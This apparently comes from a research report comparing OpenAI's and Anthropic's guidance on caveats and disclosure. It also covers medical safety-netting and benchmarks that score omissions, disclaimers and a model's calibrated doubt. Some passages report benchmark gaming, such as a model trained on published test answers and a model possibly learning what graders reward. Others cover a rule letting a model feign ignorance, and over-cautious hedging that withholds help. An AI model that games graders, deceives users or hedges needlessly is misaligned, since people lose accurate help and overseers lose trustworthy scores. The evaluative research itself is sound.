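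OpenAI revises its document often, and the wording quoted here dates from 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates. One in December 2025 added principles for users under 18, and one on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises.

### Rules for people and reasons for a model

The two companies write for different readers. OpenAI writes mainly for people who need to know what behaviour it intends, such as employees, users and policymakers, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It therefore uses explicit rules, many with examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies. Anthropic's 84-page document is written mainly for Claude itself, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.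 Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that Anthropic was moving away from a simple list of rules. It now mostly explains its reasons and relies on Claude's judgement.

Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow its rules, partly because training may not reflect the latest text or may teach the models something the company did not intend.

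| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Needless caveats | Avoid "excessive hedging", disclaimers and reminders that the model is an AI | Avoid "needless caveats", a familiar form of over-caution |
| Uncertainty | Express it when it "would (or should) influence the user's behavior" | Be "calibrated and transparent" about confidence |
| Medical, legal and financial advice | Inform without giving "definitive advice", and add a short disclaimer, a referral or both | No equivalent rule; give frank advice that suits the person, and know the limits of one's expertise |
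| Giving less than the user asked for | Provide as much permitted content as possible | Never pass off a "watered-down" result as full help |
| Disclosing what is withheld | Briefly explain why a full answer is not possible | Say what Claude can't help with, but not necessarily why |
| Risk to life | Try to prevent imminent harm, suggest precautions and give generic advice | Point to emergency services or give basic safety information |

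OpenAI and Anthropic agree that caution has downsides and that a model should not hide that it is holding back. They differ most on professional advice. OpenAI makes a disclaimer or referral the default, but lets companies that build products on its models change this. Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a conscientious professional would do in its place, and wants its advice to come from care rather than "defensive caution". Users can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help with personal struggles if there are no signs of risk.

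Under OpenAI's default, a disclaimer alone is not enough. In one of its examples, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares. A reply that only disclaims expertise and lists things to consider breaks the rule. In the approved reply, the assistant declines to give direct advice but says that index funds suit most people's goals better than individual shares, and offers to set out the case for and against the company.

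### Where a true but incomplete answer ranks

OpenAI ranks the possible results when a model is unsure, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The toothache reply from the start of this report has no clear place on that list. Every statement in it is correct, so a reviewer might rank it first or second, even though it could do more harm than no answer.

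OpenAI's section on honesty has another, more useful ranking, which puts a good answer first, then an open refusal, then a "lie of omission", defined as deliberately withholding something that would materially change what the user understands to be true. But OpenAI wrote this ranking for cases where users try to trick a model into revealing confidential information, and a model that fails to think of cold remedies isn't deliberately withholding anything.

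Under another of OpenAI's rules, a model should leave out a detail it is unsure of if the detail is not essential. This works well for an uncertain date in a history answer. But in a medical answer, a model may be unsure whether two drugs interact, and the reader may need to know about that doubt. If the model wrongly treats the interaction as nonessential, following the rule could lead it to omit the doubt.

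### Inconsistent examples about danger

OpenAI's examples show how hard it is to apply a rule about caution consistently. In one, a user on a video call is chopping vegetables with a loose grip on the knife. OpenAI rejects "You're going to hurt yourself holding the knife like that!" because it gives a warning without direction. It also rejects a reply that only recommends professional guidance, commenting "Refuses to be helpful". The approved reply points out the loose grip and suggests a video on knife handling.

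In the example just before it, a user holding a chainsaw asks how to use it. The approved reply assumes the user is a beginner and recommends professional guidance, using the same sentence that OpenAI rejects in the knife example. A chainsaw is far more dangerous than a knife, which may justify giving no instructions. But a beginner who starts it anyway will have learned nothing from the reply about avoiding injury.

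In a third example, about a strong smell of gas in a kitchen, OpenAI rejects a reply that tells the user to unplug the stove and perhaps look for a valve in the basement. That is sensible, since unplugging an appliance can make a spark and the basement may be full of gas. Yet the approved reply says only that "you might consider leaving the area immediately", and ends by explaining that the model is not a trained professional. The instruction to leave is correct and urgent, so hedging it makes nobody safer. For a stranger lingering outside a house, by contrast, OpenAI approves a list of steps to "take immediately", starting with a call to the emergency services.

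Anthropic's minimum is shorter. Like OpenAI's rule on imminent harm, it applies whatever the deploying company instructs. But a reply could meet Anthropic's minimum by giving an emergency number without telling the person to get out first. Askell and colleagues leave Claude to judge whether to include that instruction.

### The duty to say that something is missing

OpenAI illustrates disclosure with a harmless case. A developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. Giving the distance in kilometres without comment is a violation, because it misleads the user about why the answer is not in miles. The model should say it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres.

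OpenAI is stricter when local law forces a model to leave something out. Every affected reply must state what type of information is missing and why. If a long task exceeds the model's length limit, the model should explain the limit, complete the first part and offer to continue. Shortening the whole task is a violation even if the model admits it.

OpenAI makes an exception for secrets and dangerous information. If a straightforward answer would reveal either, the model should sometimes "answer as if it did not know the information". In OpenAI's example, a user lists steps for mixing three chemicals and asks about applications, hoping to confirm a recipe for a weapon. In the approved reply, the model says it doesn't know of any. Askell and colleagues are stricter about honesty. Claude may decline to answer and keep its reasons to itself, but it should basically never lie. An attacker might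 infer from an open refusal that the guess was right, but a false denial might mislead an honest chemist about a danger.

Developers who rely on user ratings may find it difficult to train a model to follow these rules. People in the study by Zheng, Hu and colleagues rated deliberately vague replies as more transparent than direct refusals.

A model also can't disclose a gap it hasn't noticed. In the toothache case, it may never have considered other medicines. OpenAI partly covers this with a guideline that models should state their assumptions and say what further information would improve the answer. "I'm assuming you take no other medicines" would satisfy that guideline, but a reader who doesn't know that cold remedies can contain paracetamol might not see why the assumption matters.

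### How doctors prepare patients for a mistake

Doctors face a similar problem when they send a patient home without a certain diagnosis. They handle it with safety-netting, which means telling the patient what is uncertain, which signs to watch for, how soon to act and where to go. The British GP Roger Neighbour popularised the term in *The Inner Consultation* (1987). He advised doctors to ask what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then.

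Almond, Mant and Thompson (2009), in *Diagnostic safety-netting*, turned this into advice for patients. The doctor should say that the diagnosis is uncertain, explain exactly what to look out for and how to get further help, and say how long the illness is likely to last. Knowing the likely duration helps patients notice that something is wrong even if no alarming symptom appears. For example, a patient whose cough was supposed to clear up in three weeks has a reason to return if it continues into the fourth.

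Doctors often fall short of this standard. Edwards, Ridd and colleagues (2019), in *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations*, analysed recordings of 318 British GP consultations with adults. The GPs gave safety-netting advice in 64.5% of consultations, but for only 46.3% of the problems patients raised. Of this advice, 47.2% was specific. GPs were more likely to give advice for acute problems and for the problem they dealt with first. They recorded it in the patient's notes for only 45% of the problems for which they gave it.

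Doctors as well as chatbots therefore often say "Come back if it doesn't get better." A GP's patient can at least ask what "better" means, and usually knows where to return. A chatbot user may have no regular doctor and may never reopen the conversation.

Patients don't always understand specific instructions either. For *Patient comprehension of emergency department care and instructions*, Engel, Heisler and colleagues (2009) interviewed 140 patients or their carers after they left American emergency departments. 78% had not fully understood what they had been told in at least one area, such as the diagnosis or when to return. They recognised their difficulty only 20% of the time. Asking "Is that clear?" would therefore miss most misunderstandings. A model could instead ask the user to say what would make them seek help, a method doctors call teach-back.

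### Weak evidence that safety-netting improves health

One of the better trials tested a booklet for parents of children with coughs, colds and similar infections. It explained how long these illnesses usually last, what treatment can do and which signs mean a child should see a doctor. Francis, Butler and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 61 practices in Wales and England to use the booklet during consultations or to continue as usual, and recruited 558 children.

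| Outcome | Booklet | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Child saw a doctor or nurse again within two weeks | 12.9% | 16.2% |
| Child received an antibiotic prescription at the first visit | 19.5% | 40.8% |

The difference in return visits was not statistically significant. The fall in antibiotic prescriptions was large, but clinicians had also received training in using the booklet and discussing antibiotics with parents, so the result does not show the effect of the warning signs alone.

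Return visits are also an ambiguous measure. Good safety-netting should bring back the few children who are getting seriously ill and reassure the parents of the rest, so the total could rise, fall or stay the same. The trial was too small to measure the most important benefit, bringing back the seriously ill children. If one child in 200 became seriously ill after the first visit, that would be about three of the 558 children.

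A much larger trial, by Blair, Young and colleagues (2023), covered almost 300 English practices. Its computer tool prompted clinicians to ask about parents' concerns, estimated the child's risk of going to hospital, and printed a personalised leaflet with safety-netting advice. The tool did not reduce antibiotic dispensing, and hospital admissions were similar in both groups. The leaflet was only one part of the package, so this does not show that specific advice is useless. But researchers have not yet shown convincingly that safety-netting prevents missed cases of serious illness.

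The case for copying it therefore rests mainly on reasoning. A person can't act on a danger that nobody has described, and a specific instruction takes only a sentence or two. The medical trials also give developers a reason to measure what people do after reading a caveat, instead of assuming a well-written one works.

### A caveat with five checkable parts

Safety-netting can turn a vague caveat into one a reviewer can check. The toothache reply ended by saying that everyone is different and suggesting a doctor if in doubt. The table lists the five parts of a better ending.

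| Part | What a reviewer checks | Wording for the toothache reply |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Does it name the fact that the answer lacks? | "I don't know what other medicines you are taking." |
| Why it matters | Does it name the harm? | "Many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol, and too much can damage your liver." |
| Trigger | Can the reader tell whether it applies? | "Check the packets. If another product lists paracetamol or acetaminophen..." |
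| Action | Does it say what to do? | "...don't take both. If you have already had more than the packet allows, contact NHS 111..." |
| Time limit | Does it say how soon? | "...now, even if you feel well." |

The trigger is the part most likely to fail. "If in doubt" works only for readers who already suspect a problem, but anyone who can read a packet can check it for an ingredient. The replies about ketone readings showed that a trigger that depends on equipment also needs an instruction for people who don't have it.

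OpenAI's medical example passes only some of these checks. A user who feels dizzy on standing up asks what is wrong. The approved reply says the typical cause is a drop in blood pressure, lists other possibilities, and recommends seeing a doctor for "sudden, frequent, or severe dizziness". This tells the user what to do and which symptoms call for it, but leaves them to decide what counts as severe. It also gives no time limit, so someone who has fainted might book an appointment for next month. The reply says certain medications can be responsible, but does not ask whether the user takes any.

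A caveat can pass all five checks and still be medically wrong. In the ketoacidosis case, ChatGPT Health gave a clear trigger, persistent vomiting, but it came too late. A reviewer without medical training can check that the parts are present, but a clinician has to judge whether the trigger comes early enough.

### Whether detailed rules would produce more boilerplate

Anthropic has a strong argument against solving this with more rules. When it published its constitution, it gave the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even if the recommendation doesn't serve that person. The model might learn the broader lesson that it cares more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. In the same way, a model trained to include five-part caveats could attach one to every answer. Readers would learn to skip them, and the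 minor warnings could weaken the serious ones, as happens with the long lists of side effects in drug advertisements.

But the five parts are harder to satisfy with stock phrases than a rule that only requires a caveat. "Consult a professional" fits an answer about toothache, a tenancy or a pension, while "Check whether your cold remedy lists paracetamol" fits only the one about toothache. A reviewer can test for boilerplate by moving the caveat to an answer on another subject. If it still makes sense there, it is a general caveat and should not count.

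This test would not stop a model from inventing a specific but far-fetched danger for every question. Developers would also have to penalise unnecessary caveats. OpenAI's rule of thumb for uncertainty already provides a suitable threshold, which is whether the information would, or should, change what the user does. Under that threshold, a model can leave out a remote risk that would not change anyone's decision, but it must mention a common ingredient that could double someone's dose.

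OpenAI argues that explicit rules make models' behaviour more predictable and let outsiders tell a fault from a deliberate choice. It also accepts that rules cannot capture everything, and says models will need broader skills, including communicating uncertainty well. A model needs judgement to decide which danger deserves a caveat, and a written standard can then specify what the caveat must contain.

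Without such a standard, it is hard to tell whether removing caveats is an improvement. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of its ChatGPT models, reduced unnecessary caveats. Users would lose nothing if the update removed only general sentences such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution". To check whether it also removed specific caveats, a reviewer would have to count the two kinds separately, before and after the update.

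## Two medical benchmarks that score what an answer leaves out

Counting caveats before and after an update would show how many had disappeared, but not whether any mattered. To judge that, a reviewer needs a list of what the answer to each question should contain. Doctors helped write such lists for two benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models). In NOHARM, built mainly by researchers at Stanford and Harvard, the penalty for a missing action is larger if leaving it out could do more harm. In OpenAI's HealthBench, an answer earns points for each item that doctors wanted it to include, and some of those items concern uncertainty.

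### How NOHARM weighs an omission

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, started from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care. In these, a primary care doctor sends a written question about a patient, and a specialist replies after reading the patient's record. The researchers turned them into a test in five steps:

1. Doctors picked out suitable cases and changed details such as exact ages and test values, so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists approved ten cases in each of ten specialties.
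2. The researchers asked eight AI models for good and bad recommendations on every case. They merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct options, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a drug.
3. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each option from 1 to 9. At 7 or above, the doctor should do it, so leaving it out is an error of omission. At 3 or below, the doctor should not do it, so recommending it is an error of commission. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean that the case for it is unclear.
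4. The distance from the middle of the scale gives the severity of the error. It is mild at 3 or 7, moderate at 2 or 8, and severe at 1 or 9. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it so.
5. An AI grader finds the actions in a model's answer and matches them to the options. A partly correct action, such as the right drug at a different dose, earns half credit.

Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Precision is the weighted share of the answer's matched recommendations that the doctors considered appropriate, and it falls when the answer contains bad advice. Recall is the weighted share of all the appropriate actions that the answer includes, and it falls when the answer leaves something out. The final score, called F1, combines them:

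F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers chose these weights because the ranking of the models changed little when they tried similar ones. The weights do not mean that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one.

### A cautious answer that scores badly

Suppose a doctor asks about a patient who takes methotrexate, an arthritis drug that can inflame the lungs, and has developed a dry cough and breathlessness. The options, ratings and answers below are invented.

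| Option | Rating | Weight | In the short answer | In the fuller answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop methotrexate now | 9 | 24 | No | Yes |
| Order a chest X-ray today | 8 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Tell the patient to go to hospital if the breathlessness gets worse | 8 | 8 | No | Yes |
| See the patient again within a week | 7 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Prescribe codeine for the cough | 2 | 8 | No | Yes |

The short answer reads, "Many things can cause a cough, so caution is sensible. Order a chest X-ray today and see the patient again within a week." It contains no bad advice, so its precision is 1. But it covers only 9 of the 41 points for appropriate actions, so its recall is 0.22 and its F1 score is 0.36.

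The fuller answer covers all 41 points but also recommends codeine, which could slow the patient's breathing. It has a precision of 0.84 (41/49), a recall of 1, and an F1 score of 0.91. A reviewer who looked only for harmful statements would prefer the short answer, even though a doctor who followed it would keep giving the drug that may be causing the illness.

General caveats score no points under this system, because "caution is sensible" does not match any option. Admitting a gap also scores no points unless the answer recommends an action on the list. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader is strict and often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it.

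### Severe errors are mostly omissions

In the first version of the study, published in December 2025, Wu and colleagues tested 31 models and found potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Omissions made up 76.6% of the errors.

The latest version adds ten variants of every case, for a total of 1,100 tasks. Each variant makes a change that should not affect the advice, such as adding an item of medical history. All the models did worse on the variants. The main comparison covers 20 general models and four clinical tools that search medical articles or guidelines before answering. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

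Many of the omissions concerned follow-up and what to tell the patient. These parts of an answer provide safety-netting, but models and doctors may not treat them as part of the question. Asking general models to be complete improved their scores, even with a limit of about 200 words, so some of the omissions did not come from a lack of knowledge. Having a strong second model review the answer also helped, particularly when the reviewer came from a different company.

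For comparison, the researchers estimated that doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than the advice of any model they tested. This is a point in favour of partial answers, but a doctor whose AI tool refuses to help can still ask the specialist instead of doing nothing. The comparison also leaves out the possibility that a doctor with a plausible partial answer will not ask the specialist.

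### What 101 doctors did with the advice

The researchers also ran a randomised trial with 101 American generalist doctors. Each wrote plans for six cases: two using internet searches and reference works but no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the 606 plans the same way as the models' answers.

Doctors scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than many of the AI systems working alone. Wu and colleagues reviewed the chats and found that GPT-5.4 had often recommended appropriate actions that the doctors left out of their plans. If the doctors had added all of its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors or GPT-5.4 did. When doctors used GPT-5.4, they sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better.

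A complete answer can therefore become partial by the time someone acts on it. The same happened in the Oxford trial, where members of the public often failed to list conditions that a chatbot had mentioned. The doctors' omissions are harder to interpret because the score doesn't show whether a doctor missed a recommendation, disagreed with it, or thought it too obvious to write down. These were also written cases, so no patient went without care because of an omission.

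### HealthBench and its points

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote the rubrics, or marking schemes, one for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. An AI grader decides whether a reply meets each criterion. The reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, including negative ones, divided by the total positive points available.

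Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to a version of the test maintained by a British government project, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is about to start insulin and fears needles and low blood sugar. A reply can earn 5 points for explaining why people need insulin, 7 for describing how to monitor its safety, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 points for inventing medical information. A fairly general caveat can earn points here, unlike in NOHARM.

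The conversations fall into seven themes. Three relate directly to hedging: responding under uncertainty (21.4% of conversations), recognising that information is missing (11.9%) and sending people to emergency care (9.6%).

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Doctors labelled each conversation in part of HealthBench by its kind of uncertainty, using three labels described in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). Uncertainty is reducible if the user has left something out or worded the question ambiguously, and irreducible if medicine itself has no clear answer. The third label is for questions with no real uncertainty.

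*ClinAlign* (2026), a paper on training models with clinicians' preferences, has similar categories but also calls uncertainty irreducible when only an examination or test could resolve it. The table combines these definitions. Its examples are invented, and the last column describes a good answer to each.

| Uncertainty | How to recognise it | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question could reduce it | The user has not mentioned something that would change the advice | "How much paracetamol can I take?" | Asks about other medicines, and says what to do if any of them contains paracetamol |
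| No question can reduce it | The evidence is unclear, or someone has to examine the patient | "Is this new lump harmless?" | Says that nobody can tell from a description, who should examine it and how soon |
| None | The question contains everything needed | "Can I take two products that both contain paracetamol?" | Says no, and explains why, without hedging |

"Everyone is different" would be a poor reply to all three. It does not ask for the missing fact in the first case or say how to get an answer in the second, and it creates doubt in the third. When a missing fact could mean there is an emergency, *ClinAlign* recommends both a targeted question and conditional advice with clear warning signs.

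Doctors often disagree about how well a reply has handled missing information. In HealthBench, at least two doctors judged whether a reply met a criterion. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the uncertainty was reducible, compared with 13.4% when it was irreducible and 13.2% when there was none. Doctors seem to agree more on what makes a good answer to an open medical question than on when a model should ask for more information before answering. HealthBench scores are therefore less reliable for the kind of question where a partial answer is most likely. However, these uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

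### Recent scores and the 2026 successor

In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with clinicians. About a third come from doctors who were deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in Becker's Physician Leadership. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians.

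*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares KMed-31B, a medical model from the South Korean company NAVER, with other models. The table shows the scores of models that reasoned before answering. HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from HealthBench.

| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.1 | 66.5 |
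| KMed-31B | 51.5 | 59.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1 | 49.3 |

NAVER used a different AI grader from OpenAI's and did not adjust for answer length, so its scores are not comparable with OpenAI's. But of the four models NAVER tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on a difficult set of exam questions and lowest on HealthBench Hard, which shows that medical knowledge alone is not enough to do well on HealthBench Hard.

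NAVER's training also shows that a developer can improve how a model handles uncertainty without teaching it much more medicine. The team trained the model on simulated consultations in which the user often left something out. The example replies identified missing facts that could change the answer, asked focused questions and stated assumptions. In the version that answers without reasoning first, scores on the hard conversations rose from 25.1 to 50.1 for uncertainty and from 22.9 to 47.3 for missing information. Accuracy on published diagnostic cases barely changed, from 75.9% to 76.1%. But the team also rewarded the model for meeting rubrics much like HealthBench's, so it may partly have learned what graders look for.

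### Credit for leaving out a disclaimer

Neither benchmark tests systematically for needless disclaimers. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *WILDSEEK*, using real questions people had put to chatbots about health, money, law and other sensitive subjects. Under their rubric, a reply passes if it has a prominent, specific disclaimer where it stands in for professional judgement, and no disclaimer "where none is warranted". For example, a reply that gives someone personal advice about debt needs a disclaimer, but one that explains what a mortgage is can pass without one.

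On average, 14.3% of replies from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed. This was the highest failure rate among the six fairness and safety problems that the researchers had an AI judge look for. The rate was 7.3% for factual questions and 21.3% for questions that called for analysis or advice.

The idea is sound, but the rubric is less balanced than it looks. Its description of a failing reply mentions only missing disclaimers, so a grader may let needless ones pass. The researchers' examples also show how hard it is to decide when a disclaimer is warranted. They marked one reply as lacking a proper disclaimer when it discussed whether a $1,000 daily limit on betting apps would reduce gambling. That is a policy question, and it is unclear which professional the reader should have consulted.

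The two people who labelled the sample agreed only moderately on this criterion until they discussed their differences. Ceron and colleagues tried two AI judges, which matched the final labels in 74% and 80% of 35 examples. The failure rates are therefore rough estimates. A reply with a good disclaimer can also pass even if it leaves out a danger, because the rubric does not list what each answer should contain.

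### Whether a model can win by listing everything

Any test that penalises omissions encourages models to mention as much as possible. In NOHARM, bad advice lowers precision, which makes this strategy less effective, but it can still work. In the methotrexate example, an answer with all four appropriate actions and three moderately harmful ones would have a precision of 41/65 and an F1 score of 0.77, more than twice the score of the short answer. Recommendations that match none of the options, such as harmless padding, do not lower the score.

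Wu and colleagues checked for this by lowering the recall scores of very long answers, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. But the prompt asked for about 200 words, so the models had little opportunity to gain from length. The check does not show what would happen if a developer trained a model to write exhaustive lists.

HealthBench has a different weakness, because points for minor items can make up for a serious omission. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth 5 points each and a vital warning worth the maximum of 10. A reply that omits only the warning scores 50 out of 60, or 83%. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, calls such scoring compensatory and instead requires answers to reach a threshold. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) goes further and gives zero to any answer with a safety-critical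 error. That rule would catch a dangerous omission only if missing warnings counted as such errors. *IatroBench* avoids the problem by reporting harm from omissions and harm from bad advice as separate scores.

Longer answers tend to score better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same medical questions and found that, on one set of questions, doubling the length went with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to a given question also scored higher, but a model that wrote more than twice as much as another had almost the same average score. The graders seem to have rewarded answers for the criteria they covered rather than for length itself, and covering more criteria usually takes more words.

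Training on rubrics does not necessarily make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the average answer shrank from 683 to 364 tokens (words or parts of words) after such training. The paper cautions that short answers can still result from shortcuts.

OpenAI now adjusts HealthBench Professional scores for length, deducting about 2.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000, according to *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system made up of several AI agents. In response, its developers told the system how long its answers should be. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which by itself reduced the penalty by about 4.7 points, and the score improved. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters did worst because they left out things the rubric required.

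A length penalty discourages padding, but the length that scores best may not be best for the reader. The penalty is the same whether the extra sentence is a stock phrase or a warning about an overdose. A developer who trims answers to raise the score would find it easy to cut a warning that the rubric does not mention.

### Missing evidence from patients

None of these tests followed patients. Wu and colleagues caution that their harm rates describe performance on the chosen cases and do not predict how often real patients would be harmed. A missing blood test may do no harm if the doctor orders it anyway, and an omission the experts rated as mild could matter a lot to a patient who never goes back to the doctor. The Oxford trial also showed that a good score on written cases is weak evidence about results at home.

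The doctors' scores also raise doubt about what HealthBench measures. Doctors who wrote replies without AI scored 13% on the original test, compared with 49% for the best models of April 2025. The models are unlikely to have been almost four times as good at medicine. Doctors probably write shorter replies, and a rubric with many criteria rewards thoroughness. A doctor can also leave something for the next appointment, whereas each HealthBench conversation ends with a single reply.

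### Who built the tests

OpenAI built both versions of HealthBench and uses them to promote its own models, so it has an interest in the results. Involving so many doctors reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it, because OpenAI decided which behaviours to test and how to combine the marks. NAVER's results are mildly reassuring because Claude Opus 5 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional, even though an OpenAI model did the grading. But NAVER was also promoting a product, and its own model came first on HealthBench Hard.

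NOHARM was created mostly by academic doctors, though some also do paid work for AI companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta. AI models proposed the options that the experts rated, so the list could lack an important action that no model suggested, though the specialists' checks reduce that risk. Graders from Google and Anthropic both ranked OpenAI's models highest among the general models, which suggests that the graders were not simply favouring their own companies' models.

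The researchers published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. A model they trained on the published answers did almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones, so they could detect this kind of cheating. None of the models they compared showed such a gap.

### The effect of a caveat on its reader

Suppose two replies to the person with toothache contain the same warning about cold remedies, but one opens with it and the other lists it as the fourteenth of its precautions. An AI grader reads both replies to the end and can give each full credit for the warning, but the person might never reach the fourteenth item. HealthBench might take off only a few points for poor presentation, since about 8% of its criteria concern communication quality.

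None of the three tests measures whether a caveat changes what the reader does. NOHARM's trial comes closest, because it recorded which recommendations doctors put in their plans. But the doctors could judge the advice for themselves, and the researchers did not vary the wording or position of a warning to see which version the doctors followed.

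## Matching a model's words of doubt to its reliability

A reader who notices a hedge still has to decide how much weight to give it. If a chatbot writes "this is probably safe with your blood pressure tablets", the word "probably" is useful only if such statements are true less often than unhedged ones and more often than ones with "possibly". The model therefore has to estimate its own reliability well enough to be useful and choose words that match the estimate, and the reader has to understand those words as intended.

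### Confident wording for shaky answers

Researchers often estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. If it makes the same claim in 18 of 20 attempts, its confidence in that claim is about 90%. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 16 models and 10 sets of questions. An AI judge then rated how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1.

Their faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and decisiveness. Suppose a model states flatly that two drugs are safe together (decisiveness 1.0) but repeats the claim in only 8 of 20 attempts (confidence 0.4). The gap is 0.6, so the claim scores 0.4. The researchers weighted all confidence levels equally, so a model that always sounded certain would score about 0.5.

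Without an instruction to express doubt, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often didn't hedge at all, even when their answers changed between attempts. Short instructions to hedge when unsure helped a little. With the best instruction for each set of questions, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62.

Liu and colleagues got better results from longer prompts, which told the model that it was good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging language. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o-Mini's score rose from 0.57 with a short instruction to 0.75 with the longer prompt. It reached 0.69 when the prompt included the examples but didn't tell the model it was good at this, so much of the gain came from the examples. Accuracy stayed about the same.

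A model can get a high faithfulness score even if its hedges do not track its errors, because it can repeat the same mistake every time. If it says 20 times out of 20 that a cold remedy contains no paracetamol, and the remedy does contain it, its confidence is 100% and stating the false claim without a hedge counts as perfectly faithful.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared models' hedging with their accuracy. They collected people's ratings of how confident various hedged sentences sounded, and trained a small model to predict these ratings. They then used the predictions to measure calibration error, the average gap between the confidence an answer conveys and how often such answers are right.

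On a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-5-mini was right about 20% of the time and its calibration error was 48 percentage points. The error fell to 34 points when the researchers told it to hedge if unsure. On an easier set, it fell from 25 points to 21. Asking for hedges made the model's wording a better guide to its reliability, but readers who took that wording literally would still trust the model far too much on difficult questions.

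### No stable meaning for "probably"

These tests assume that "probably" means the same thing when a model uses it as when a person does. A model might instead use such words in its own consistent way, which a regular user could learn. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, it calculated the model's average confidence in sentences containing that phrase, again by repeating the questions.

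They then tested how well these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points on questions of the same kind and 26 points on other kinds. A user who had learned how confident GPT-5 is when it says "probably" about history could therefore badly misjudge its confidence when it says "probably" about medicine.

Different phrases also stood for similar levels of confidence. When GPT-5's confidence was averaged for each phrase, the spread of those averages was about 16% of their mean. If the mean were 80%, most phrases would stand for a confidence within roughly 13 points of it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the spread was only 8%.

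Most models ranked the phrases fairly consistently from one set of questions to another, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Readers can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from its choice of hedge.

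When Liu and Cohan tried one of the longer prompts from *MetaFaith* on four models, each model's phrases became harder to tell apart by confidence. A prompt can bring a model's overall tone closer to its confidence without making its vocabulary more precise.

### Questions with no right answer on the list

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. For each question, the models chose an answer and stated their confidence as a number. On the original questions, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time, with an average confidence of 81%. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%.

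The researchers then replaced the right answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Chose "insufficient information" | 19.2% | 38.2% |
| Average stated confidence | 69% | 86% |
| Chose a wrong answer with high confidence (80% or more) | 18.6% | 42.8% |

GPT-5 chose a wrong answer more often than GPT-4o but was much less likely to do so with high confidence. Its stated confidence gave some warning but was still far too high, averaging 69% in a test where four out of five of its choices were wrong. Good calibration on ordinary questions did not carry over to questions with something missing.

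The test only partly resembles a patient leaving out a symptom, because the questions kept all their clinical details and lacked only the correct option. A model that worked out the right diagnosis but couldn't find it on the list might reasonably have judged "insufficient information" to be false too.

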